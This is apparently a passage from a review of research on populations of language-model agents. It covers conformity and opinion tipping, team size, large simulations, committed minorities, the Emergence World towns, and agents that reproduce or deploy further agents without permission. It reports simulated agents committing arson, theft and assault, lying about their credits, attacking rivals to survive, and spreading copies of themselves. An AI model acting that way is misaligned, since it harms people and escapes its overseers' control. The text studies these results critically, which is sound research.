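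AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people a person can supposedly maintain social relationships with. The comparison is loose, because reading a list of letters is very different from knowing 150 people. In *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show one basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

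A bigger problem is that each additional agent adds a line to the prompt, so the weaker majority-following could be a response to a larger crowd or just to a longer text. As a control, De Marzo and colleagues asked the models to name the more frequent letter in a sequence. When the counts were close, no model's accuracy fell by more than seven percentage points as the sequence grew from 51 to 501 letters. A simple inability to count is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the sequences didn't contain the agents' names, so they were shorter and easier to read than the lists in the experiment.

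De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found no such weakening in newer models. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, they tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The majority force stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion weakened. The test covered only three pairs of opinions, which were real political positions instead of letters. Still, the decline in the earlier study now looks specific to the models it tested rather than a general effect of group size.

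If agents follow the majority more and their own bias less, a large group can more easily get stuck on a position its agents would not normally choose. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly divided always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly all the groups stayed with it.

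The two lines of research don't contradict each other, because Flint and colleagues mostly study which option wins, while De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia study whether the group agrees at all. De Marzo and colleagues randomly swapped the opinions' names to remove any preference between them.

### Larger teams and task performance

Whether adding another agent improves the result on a task depends largely on whether the agents talk to each other. When they answer separately and vote, independent errors tend to cancel out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites steady gains from such voting, including a score of 89% with five agents on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But agents that only vote can't affect one another, so they don't form a population in the sense used here.

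In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues studied teams of one to eight agents that talk to each other. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and then the first agent gave the team's answer. Small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse as the team grew. For models with around 70 billion parameters, they report that performance typically rose to a peak and then fell, and that it fell more steeply on logic and algebra than on factual questions.

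Longer conversations could explain the fall, so the researchers added neutral filler to give teams of every size the same amount of text. In abstract algebra, the larger Qwen model scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. Li and colleagues conclude that coordination itself causes the decline. However, each subject had only 17 questions, each asked three times, so these scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The drop of four answers between four agents and eight is well within chance, especially since repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that scores decline or that coordination is the cause.

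Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that larger systems were more accurate only if the underlying model was capable enough, and that performance peaked at intermediate complexity. They attribute the later decline to timeouts and limits of the evaluation. Larger systems may need more time than a fixed limit allows.

Another way to judge a team is by how many different answers it produces. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculated an effective number of answers for teams of up to 30 agents. This number is 1 if all agents give the same answer, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and about 1.4 if 27 agents give one answer and three give another. In their main experiments, copies of one small model answered separately and then revised their answers twice after reading everyone else's.

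On difficult arithmetic problems, the figure levelled off at about 1.8. It rose to about 6 with 30 agents in two control conditions, one that showed each agent only its own previous answer and one that showed it answers to unrelated questions of about the same length. The loss of variety therefore comes from reading relevant answers, not from revising or having more text.

On multiple-choice questions, debating teams levelled off at about 1.2, mainly because copies of the same model already agreed almost completely before the discussion began. Adding more copies can't help much if they all make the same mistakes.

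Less variety isn't always bad, since a team also loses variety when it converges on the right answer. On the arithmetic problems, more agents switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But the debating teams were no more accurate than teams in the matching control without relevant answers, so most of the gain seems to come from giving agents a second look. For open-ended work such as generating ideas, where variety is the aim, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that larger groups and denser communication made agents converge too early.

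Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted the results for 7 to 30 agents from the results of teams of two, three and five, with an average error of at most 12%. Such small pilots don't work for every outcome. For example, a pilot with five Llama agents would predict the wrong word for "straight" and "gay".

### What else changes with the number of agents

Adding agents usually changes other things too, and researchers have to decide which of them to hold fixed.

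| What changes | Example | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per agent | With 1,000 encounters in total, each of 10 agents has 200, but each of 1,000 agents has two | Let the total grow in proportion to the group |
| Text each agent reads | A list of everyone's opinions has 19 lines for 20 agents and 499 for 500 | Limit the memory, show a random sample of fixed size, or add filler |
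| Total computation | Eight agents in Li and colleagues' design make 25 model calls, and one agent makes four | Give a single agent or smaller team the same budget |

In Flint and colleagues' experiments, agents in groups of every size have two encounters per population round on average and remember at most five encounters. Without the fixed encounter rate, large groups might fail to agree only because their agents had barely met.

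Filler makes the prompts equally long but not equally informative. The unrelated answers in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment are a better control because they resemble real messages in style as well as length. The drawback of a random sample is that an agent that sees 20 of 500 opinions gets a less accurate picture of the majority than one that sees them all, which may itself change the agent's behaviour.

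Computation can grow much faster than the number of agents. In Li and colleagues' design, every agent rereads the whole conversation at each call. A single agent reads 6 earlier messages over its four calls, while a team of eight reads 300 over its 25 calls, which is 50 times as many. Sander and colleagues, who recommend passing on summaries, found that costs rose roughly in proportion to the size of the system.

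If each agent has the same number of encounters, a larger group has more encounters in total and needs more computation, so researchers cannot hold both encounters per agent and total computation fixed as the group grows. Researchers studying how a population behaves should fix what each agent experiences and accept the extra computation. They should fix the total budget if they want to learn whether a larger team is worth paying for.

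Some differences are inherent to group size, such as how often an agent meets the same partner. Two agents always meet each other, so the prompt accurately describes their interaction as a repeated game with "Player 2". In a group of 1,000, an agent hardly ever meets the same partner twice within its memory. No control can remove this difference without also removing the effect of size.

### What a million-agent simulation contains

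Very large simulations usually rely on many agents sharing one stored behaviour. When Flint and colleagues simulate a million agents, the program stores a memory for each agent, but each memory can only be in one of 1,365 states. Agents whose memories are in the same state have the same probability of choosing each word.

Using the table instead of calling the model separately for each agent loses little in this case, because two copies of the model with the same memory would receive equivalent prompts and give the same probabilities. If the table is accurate, the simulation shows what a million copies of the model would do in this game, but it contains no more variety than the game allows.

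Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, used a rougher form of sharing to simulate New York City's 8.4 million residents during the COVID-19 pandemic. They grouped agents by characteristics such as age, gender and income. For each group, they asked GPT-3.5 whether such a person would go to work or isolate at home, given local case numbers, how long the pandemic had lasted and any stimulus payment. Simulating one weekly decision for every resident took about 400 queries, or one for every 21,000 agents.

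Agents in the same group can act differently because the program draws each agent's decision separately. If two of three queries to the model return yes, each agent goes to work with a probability of two thirds. But three yes-or-no answers can produce only four probabilities: 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Querying the model more often gives finer estimates, and Chopra and colleagues found that it improved GPT-3.5's results.

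They also compared three ways of simulating the city, allowing at most 300 queries per step. The errors are mean squared errors in forecasts, so lower is better:

| Source of behaviour | Agents | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model answers | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| A separate query for each agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

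Shared answers clearly gave the best results for the money, but this doesn't show that they are as good as individual ones. The version with individual queries had only 300 agents, each representing 28,000 people, which is too few to reproduce how a disease spreads through millions of households and workplaces. A fair test of sharing would give both versions the same number of agents, which is affordable when simulating a small town.

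The 8.4 million agents have their own households, workplaces and infections, and the disease spreads through contact in these places. The language model has a much smaller role. It receives figures such as the number of cases, but no messages from other agents, and it generates answers for types of people instead of individuals. Querying it separately for each agent with the same prompt wouldn't add much variety, because the prompt would still contain nothing else about that agent.

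The number of agents alone gives little idea of how much of a simulation comes from a language model. Researchers who report a million agents should also report how many model calls they made, how many different prompts they used, and whether an agent's history could change its prompt.

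## How the mix of agents changes the outcome

Two groups of the same size can behave very differently if they contain different agents. Agents can differ in four ways, and a researcher can vary each way independently.

| Difference | What the researcher changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The language model that produces the agent's answers | A town where some agents run on Claude and others on Gemini |
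| Role or personality | The description of itself that the agent reads | "Conflict mediator", or a high level of agreeableness |
| Information | Facts that only some agents receive | The private briefs in Zheng and colleagues' budget committees |
| Commitment | Whether the agent responds to others at all | An agent that plays Q in every encounter |

Different causes of an agent's behavior are easy to confuse. If an agent keeps setting fire to buildings, the cause could be its model, a role with instructions to stir up conflict, knowledge of who robbed it, or a script that starts fires whatever happens. An experiment can separate these causes only if they vary independently.

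### Committed minorities

Commitment is the simplest difference between agents to study, because researchers know in advance what a committed agent will do. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli started groups in complete agreement on one of two letters, Q or M. Every agent's memory contained only successful encounters with that letter. They then introduced committed agents that always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could switch the whole group. They did ten runs per test, or three for Llama 3.

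| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

At 67%, the committed agents are no longer a minority. In similar laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

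Comparisons between the models need care because the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters and the others five. A shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn, since agents forget old successes sooner. The time limit also matters, because a smaller minority might have succeeded in a longer run.

Comparisons within one model are safer. It took five committed agents to overturn either convention in Claude groups, which fits their lack of a clear collective bias. Llama 3 and Llama 2 groups both strongly favoured M when they started from scratch, yet one committed agent could overturn Q in a Llama 3 group, while it took 11 in a Llama 2 group. How often groups settle on one convention is therefore a poor guide to how many committed agents it takes to overturn the other.

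A single agent in a group of 48 can't convert the others just by meeting them all, because each agent remembers only its last three encounters and only about three agents at a time remember meeting it. The new letter has to spread among the ordinary agents, which happens if an agent that has just failed with Q tries M on its next partner. Ashery and colleagues found that Llama 3 agents never strayed from an established letter on their own but were easily disturbed. Llama 3.1 agents strayed more often, but their responses pulled the group back to M.

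The zero in the table is for the Llama 3.1 groups, which abandoned Q without any committed agents. If the researchers had started their tests with one committed agent, they would have recorded a tipping point of 4% and credited that agent with a change that would have happened anyway. Experiments on committed minorities therefore need control runs without a minority.

### What happens after the committed agents leave

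De Marzo and colleagues also removed the committed agents again, to see whether the group would change back. As in their earlier experiments, an agent had no memory and saw what every other agent supported. This time they used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "cats" and "dogs", and kept the models' own preferences in the formula:

*P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}*

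As before, m is the first opinion's lead in the group and β is the majority force. The new term h is the agents' bias, which is positive if they lean towards the first opinion.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group moves towards it. But if 95% of the group supports the second opinion, an agent picks the first only about 6% of the time. The first opinion's share then stops growing at about 6%, and the group stays with the second opinion, which it would not have chosen from an even start. If h is 0.3, the first opinion's share keeps growing until most of the group supports it.

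A large group can get stuck if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough:

*|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)*

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the theory by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on the disfavoured side from those where they recovered.

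The committed agents had lasting effects only on groups that could get stuck in an opinion. In one demonstration, the researchers added 35 committed agents to 50 Gemma agents that favoured "gender self-identification". The group switched to "biological sex classification" and kept that opinion after the 35 had left. For some pairs of opinions, adding fewer than five committed agents to a group of 50 switched it permanently. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

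These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the naming game. De Marzo and colleagues divide the number of committed agents by the number of ordinary ones, so 35 committed agents added to 50 ordinary ones count as 70%, although they make up 41% of the enlarged group.

The paper calls a stuck group "misaligned" and warns that such groups would deviate from human values, but the experiment measures only whether a group departs from its usual preference. A group stuck on "dogs" would count as misaligned if its agents leaned towards "cats". The result is still worrying where a developer has deliberately trained in the preference, because testing single agents would not reveal that the group can lose it. The exact list of vulnerable pairs is less certain, since rewording the prompt could change whether a pair is vulnerable.

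Every group in the study consisted of copies of one model, but the formula can be used to estimate how a mixed group would behave. If some agents in the stuck group with β = 2 and h = 0.2 were replaced with a model that follows the majority equally strongly but has a bias of 0.4, the outcome would depend on how many were replaced. In a very large group, replacing 20% would leave it stuck and replacing 30% would free it, so a gradual change in composition can have a sudden effect. Mixing models from different developers may help less than this example suggests, because most pairs of models in the study tended to lean the same way.

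### Average personality and variety

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the personalities of agents on a simulated social network across 991 runs, most with 100 agents. Each agent's prompt described its level of each "Big Five" trait: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The agents posted, replied and followed one another for 30 rounds. They also reported their opinions privately at regular intervals, on a scale from −3 to 3, so that an agent's willingness to post did not affect the measurement.

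Bin Tareaf's design varies the average level of a personality trait separately from how much the trait differs between agents. With Llama 3.1 8B, raising average agreeableness lowered the variance of opinions from 1.34 to 0.30, while raising average neuroticism increased it to 2.71. When only the variety of personalities increased, opinions became more spread out, but the network became less divided into like-minded camps. Bin Tareaf calls the uniform societies "consensual echo chambers", but acknowledges that the effect is partly arithmetic, because when nearly everyone agrees, nearly every link connects two agents that agree.

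More openness increased polarisation among disagreeable agents but reduced it among agreeable ones, so a study that varied openness alone could find either result. The pattern appeared in more than one model, although the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B depends heavily on influential data points.

An agent may not take on the personality it is assigned, so Bin Tareaf gave each model a 120-item personality questionnaire. One model's scores put nine assigned personalities in almost the right order of agreeableness, but the highest and lowest were only 0.71 points apart on a five-point scale, and changing the mix of agents barely affected how they behaved. Without the questionnaire, this could have looked like evidence that personality doesn't matter. After seeing this case, Bin Tareaf added a rule that excluded models with differences this small.

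Another test in the same societies gave agents different information. Agents had to choose between two candidates. All knew eight facts that favoured the weaker candidate, and each also received two facts from a private set that favoured the better one. No agent could identify the better candidate alone, so the group could succeed only if agents shared what they knew. Because agents start with different facts, this design makes it possible to measure the value of exchanging information.

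### Five towns in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared underlying models by running five copies of a ten-agent town for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The ten roles were the same in every town.

Agents lost energy constantly and needed credits to restore it. They died if their energy ran out or if the others voted to remove them. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the developer's announcement, and cover punches, thefts and arson:

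| Town | Recorded crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The totals are hard to compare because the towns ran for different lengths of time. Gemini's town had almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also ran almost four times as long. Both had at least 4.5 crimes per agent per day. GPT-5-mini's agents cast no votes and failed to keep themselves alive, so their low total doesn't mean the town was well run.

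The figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent, although the numbers varied. It is therefore believable that Claude's towns were much more peaceful than Gemini's under these conditions. But we can't tell from this how much the crime totals vary between runs, and they varied enormously in the similar town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built.

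The crime count for the mixed town is uncertain even for the published run. The announcement gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, but another passage in the paper gives 56.

Emergence AI explicitly declined to make causal claims about the models. But the *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) presented the results as a comparison in which Claude was "the safest", without mentioning that each figure came from a single run.

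### What a recorded crime means

Agents committed crimes by choosing tools from a menu that the researchers had written. The researchers included tools for punching, stealing and arson, they wrote, "to create genuine moral dilemmas". The tool descriptions stated that these acts were crimes, but the prompt also gave agents reasons to commit them. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, directly before the warning that violence was a crime. The instructions for one role included "take what you can".

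The experiment therefore measures how readily a model uses a forbidden option that is clearly labelled and sometimes rewarded. This matters because real agents also have tools they should not use in some situations. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a model would think of a harmful act on its own. A useful control would remove the reward for violence but keep the tools. If the crimes mostly disappeared, the prompt would explain much of the difference between the towns.

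Counting only these tools also misses other misconduct. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to look for lies and checked its findings against the towns' records. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases of agents falsely claiming to have no credits, at 18, compared with 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Grok town ran for much less time, so its rate per agent per day was about the same as the Claude town's. The counts exaggerate the number of separate lies, since one lie told to five agents counts as five.

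The researchers chose cheaper models, including "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions, because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, so the results don't rank the developers' best systems. The models also aren't all of the same class, since Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range.

### Did the agents change each other?

Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the Claude-only town. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that agents adopt the standards of those around them. Emergence AI argues from this result that safety is a property of the whole population.

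The evidence about Claude comes from a single episode. Flora, which ran on Gemini, burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade and burned the public library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These are the only three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. Kade had committed none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, compared with three in 4,122 in the mixed town. If three violations were spread at random among all of Kade's actions, there would be a one-in-three chance of all three falling in the mixed town. The other agents in the Claude town also committed none, which strengthens the contrast a little, but Kade's three violations were all part of one act of retaliation, so they are close to a single observation.

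Kade may also have been equally willing to retaliate in both towns, but nobody burned down its home in the Claude town. That would be a simpler explanation of the episode than a change in its standards.

The change among Grok agents was much larger. They broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained them, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". Influence from neighbours could explain a change in either direction, so the idea needs a more precise prediction before these data can support it.

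The difference between the towns could also come from the roles Grok was given. In the mixed town, Grok ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. In the Grok town, it also ran the conflict mediator, who was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the resource strategist, who was told to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". Both joined in the violence on the first day. In the mixed town, Gemini ran these two roles and the behaviour analyst.

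Akkil and colleagues reply that an agent's behaviour depended on its model and not its role. Kade, a risk researcher, broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town, and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok town. But Kade's neighbours differed between the two towns, as did its model. Agents on the same model also behaved very differently within the mixed town. Flora and Mira, both on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 listed violations, while the third Gemini agent committed three.

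Crime in the mixed town levelled off. The paper suggests this may reflect restraint within the population, while the announcement links it to the deaths of seven agents, which could no longer commit crimes. Mira, one of the two main offenders, had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

### Replacing agents two at a time

A model can affect a town through what its own agents do and through how they change the behaviour of others. Records of who committed each crime aren't enough to separate these effects, because they can't show what an agent would have done among different neighbours.

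In a hypothetical town of ten agents, some run on model A and the rest on model B. The A agents might always commit 2 crimes each and the B agents 12. Alternatively, the two models could respond identically, with a base rate of 2 crimes per agent, but each B agent in the town provokes every agent, including itself, to commit one extra crime.

| Agents on model B | Total crimes in either case | Crimes per A agent if only its own model matters | Crimes per A agent if B agents provoke others |
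|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 120 | no A agents left | no A agents left |

The totals are the same for every mix, so only the behaviour of the remaining A agents can distinguish the two explanations. One mixed town with four models can't reliably distinguish them, because if its Claude agents behave differently, the cause could be Gemini, Grok, GPT-5-mini, a combination of them, the assignment of roles or chance.

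A better design would use two models at a time and run towns with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 agents on model B. For each run, the researchers would randomly choose which roles the B agents fill, so that over many runs both models play every role. They would estimate the difference between the models by comparing A and B agents with the same role and the same mix of neighbours. They would measure B's effect on others by tracking how A agents change as more of their neighbours run on B. Using six mixes could also reveal a sudden change like the one in the conformity example, which a single half-and-half town would miss.

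The prompts should not name the underlying model, because an agent might act on what it has read about that model. The prompts in Emergence World did name it. Researchers should count crimes per day alive, since agents that die early have less time to commit them, and each run should provide one average rate for the A agents and one for the B agents.

If runs varied as much as the five in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, detecting a difference of 50 crimes between two mixes would take about 17 runs of each, or about 100 runs for all six mixes. The five published towns contained 70,489 actions, so 100 similar runs would need about 1.4 million. Fewer runs would be enough to estimate a trend across all six mixes or to detect a larger difference. Runs could also be shortened to save money, since the published towns had clearly diverged within the first week. Testing every pair of the four models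 would take six such series.

To find out what the Claude agents are reacting to, the researchers could replace the Gemini agents with committed agents, which follow a fixed script. The script would burn down the same agent's home on the same days in every run, so the provocation would not vary. If the Claude agents retaliated against the scripted agents as often as against Gemini, the fires alone would be enough to explain the retaliation.

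## Populations in which agents create new agents

If agents can create other agents, the researcher chooses only the starting size and mix of the population. After that, both depend on what happens during the run. An experiment that starts with 20 agents may end with none or with hundreds, and most of the remaining agents may descend from just one of the original 20.

### Three things called replication

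People use the word "replication" for three processes that require very different abilities.

| Process | What happens | What the new agent starts with | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a helper | An agent hands part of its task to a new session of a language model | A description of the subtask | The task and the operator's settings |
| Reproducing in a simulated world | An agent picks "reproduce" from a list, and the experimenter's program adds an agent | A name, some energy and sometimes inherited traits | The rules of the simulation |
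| Copying a working system | An agent gets another copy of itself running on a different computer | The agent's program, with a copy of the model or access to it | Computing power, permissions and shutdowns |

Developers now train some models specifically to delegate work to helpers. A helper belongs to the population while it can affect the other agents, but it usually stops running when its subtask ends. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a controlling agent and its helpers as one unit if they act as a single system. They count a copied system only if it is running and can help add more systems. Copying a file or restarting a program doesn't enlarge the population.

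An agent needs no technical skill to reproduce in a simulated world. The simulation program adds a name to its list of agents and starts sending the same language model another series of prompts. A population of 500 such agents therefore doesn't show that the model could copy itself.

The processes also differ in what the new agent inherits. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, produces an exact duplicate. Evolution needs inherited differences, so a model that spreads only by copying its weights can't evolve. Hintze also built tiny models that write out a program for training their own offspring, and ran them in a sandbox without network access. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. When Hintze added comments,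 which the computer ignores, to the programs, an error in a comment passed to later generations. Training a large model's offspring from scratch is still far too expensive.

But an agent also has instructions and a memory, and these can vary even if the weights don't. Populations of LLM agents can therefore evolve through changes in this text, which is what agents inherit in the simulations below.

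### Unlimited growth on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, modelled their experiment on Sugarscape. Agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with scattered energy sources. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and stepping onto a source gives 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Creating an offspring uses 150 units, as much as three sources provide.

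To study reproduction, the researchers turned off attacks and sharing and set no limit on the population. It grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few agents died. Every new agent needs its own calls to the language model, so the cost grew just as fast. The researchers therefore ran this experiment with only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and it isn't clear whether agents using larger models would have reproduced more or less.

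Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the agents reproduced spontaneously, "suggesting intrinsic reproductive drives". Their published prompt includes the option to reproduce and the energy required, though it doesn't instruct agents to do so. Its answer format lists "reproduce" as one of six actions at every step, and the prompt also includes each agent's parent and descendants. An agent choosing at random would reproduce, on average, in one of every six steps when it had enough energy. Energy was also easy to get. In a separate test, a lone GPT-4.1 agent gathered almost 3,000 units in 200 steps, enough for about 20 offspring. The population could therefore grow exponentially even if the agents had little or no preference for reproducing.

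The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but they report no such baseline for reproduction. A fairer test would include agents that act at random, and would give every agent a second action that also uses 150 units but does nothing. The prompt could describe reproduction neutrally, as using 150 units to make another agent appear. If agents still created new agents much more often than they chose the useless action, a preference for reproduction would be more plausible.

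Another argument in the paper is based on when agents reproduced. Most did so soon after reaching 150 units of energy, while others saved up more first. Agents with a higher average energy at reproduction also varied more in that energy. This pattern resembles Taylor's law, a regularity in animal populations. The rules explain part of it, since no agent can reproduce below 150 units, so an agent whose average is close to 150 cannot vary much.

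The evidence for a wider survival instinct is mixed. When the researchers put two agents with 20 units each in a world without food, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" lowered GPT-4o's rate to 16.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, the change from five attacks to one has a p-value of about 0.08.

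In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from behind a zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% when the path was safe to 33.3% when it crossed the zone, but three of the larger models always complied. An agent that dies on the way also fails to bring back the treasure, so refusing to go is not clear evidence that it puts survival before the task.

### Lifespans, inheritance and written objects

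*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, adds limited lifespans and inherited traits. Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each on a 50-by-50 grid. They lose one unit per step and die within 100 steps. Producing an offspring uses 50 units, plus any energy the parent gives it. All the agents run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

Each agent's prompt describes seven personality traits, such as honesty and dominance, on a scale from −1 to 1. An offspring inherits its parent's values, but each has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount, typically around 0.3. Agents also have a fertility value from 0 (no interest in reproduction) to 1 (an extremely high desire for it). The researchers set this value between 0.5 and 1, so every prompt describes at least a moderate desire for offspring. Reproduction in this world is therefore not evidence of a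 spontaneous drive either.

Agents can also create artifacts, which are written notes that other agents can find, read, edit, carry away or destroy. A note can outlast its author, so later generations can build on it.

The researchers compared eight conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps in each. The table gives averages for six of them. Of the other two, one removed the personality traits and the other deducted 10 units of energy per artifact.

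| Condition | Difference from the standard version | Length of run in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| No motivation | The prompt gives only the rules and doesn't invite agents to choose their own goals | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | The prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
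| Inert | Agents can't see artifacts after creating them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food and a 20-step memory | 419 | 3.70 |

The creative populations died out with their founders or soon after, because their agents wrote a great deal but hardly looked for food or reproduced.

The abundance condition should be compared with the long-memory condition, since the two differ only in the amount of food. Populations with more food died out sooner, which is surprising, but five runs per condition are too few to be confident in this result. The researchers attribute the shorter runs with long memory to "cognitive load", which they could test by replacing the memory with irrelevant text of the same length.

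Being able to read artifacts did not help populations last longer, since the inert populations survived longest, but it did help agents build on earlier work. The longest chain of artifacts, each based on an earlier one, averaged 175 in the standard version and 51 in the inert one. *TerraLingua* concludes that a longer memory did not improve cultural development. Yet the longest chains in the longer-memory condition averaged 200, in runs less than half as long as the standard ones.

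### A language model as anthropologist

One run can produce thousands of artifacts, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to read the logs, and called this observer the AI Anthropologist. It analysed each run only after the run had ended, so it could not influence the agents. It labelled behaviour with terms from a fixed list, such as altruism, hierarchy and division of labour, and had to support its labels with exact quotations. It also scored how novel the artifacts were and identified which ones had inspired others.

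The researchers checked the labels by having the model reread the log and approve, correct or discard each one. They averaged five separate scores for novelty. The second reading can catch invented quotations, and averaging reduces random variation, but neither can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. The researchers say they also compared the observer's analyses with human assessments, but they report no results. This omission matters because models and people can disagree considerably on such judgements, as they did in *The PIMMUR Principles* about which prompts steer agents.

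The inert condition happens to test the observer's accuracy. Agents in this condition could not read any artifacts, yet the observer still found chains of 51. Some of these links may be real, because agents could keep notes about their own artifacts and mention them to others. The rest would be false, and the standard version's chains of 175 probably include false links as well.

The action logs support some of the observer's findings. The observer labelled agents as aggressive most often in the inert condition, where agents took energy from each other far more often than in the other conditions. A program can count such actions exactly, so researchers should use a language model only for what a program can't count.

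Claims about institutions are harder to accept. The observer classified artifacts as "governance" by their text. One contains an order for all beings to report to position (0,6), but positions in this world are relative to the reader, so agents who read the order in different cells would go to different places. The paper doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. Likewise, a note that assigns roles shows that an agent wrote about a division of labour, but the agents may not have followed it.

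The paper also reports that artifacts reached 41% of agents in the same community but only 6% of outsiders. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers defined communities by which agents had met, talked and exchanged artifacts, and agents normally have to visit an artifact's cell to read it.

### Why 1.1 successors and 0.9 lead to opposite outcomes

A branching model is the simplest description of a population that creates its own members. Each agent leaves *R* successors on average, so one agent becomes an average of *Rⁿ* agents after *n* generations. If *R* is 1.1, the average is about 117 after 50 generations. If *R* is 0.9, it falls to 0.005 and the line almost certainly dies out, having produced an average of ten agents in total, including the founder.

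The average of 117 is not a typical result. Suppose each agent's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution. With *R* = 1.1, about 82% of lines that start with one agent die out, most of them early. The lines that survive for 50 generations average about 660 agents. With 20 founders, as in *TerraLingua*, the chance that every line dies out is about 2%. A researcher who sees a single agent's line die out therefore learns very little about whether a larger population would grow.

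*R* changes during a run. As a population grows, each agent usually finds less food, so *R* falls until the population levels off or shrinks. Collaboration could instead increase *R* as the population grows.

### How collaboration could create a minimum size for growth

Crawley and Tanaka modelled agents that deploy further agents without permission. They begin with agents that work separately. In each time interval, each agent tries to add others and succeeds with probability *q*, adding κ agents on average when it does. A share μ of the existing agents is lost in the same interval. A population of any size grows if κ*q* is greater than μ, because doubling the number of agents doubles both additions and losses. This is a branching model with *R* = κ*q*/μ.

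If all *N* agents collaborate on a single attempt, its chance of success, *p(N)*, can rise with their number:

*τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]*

*p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)*

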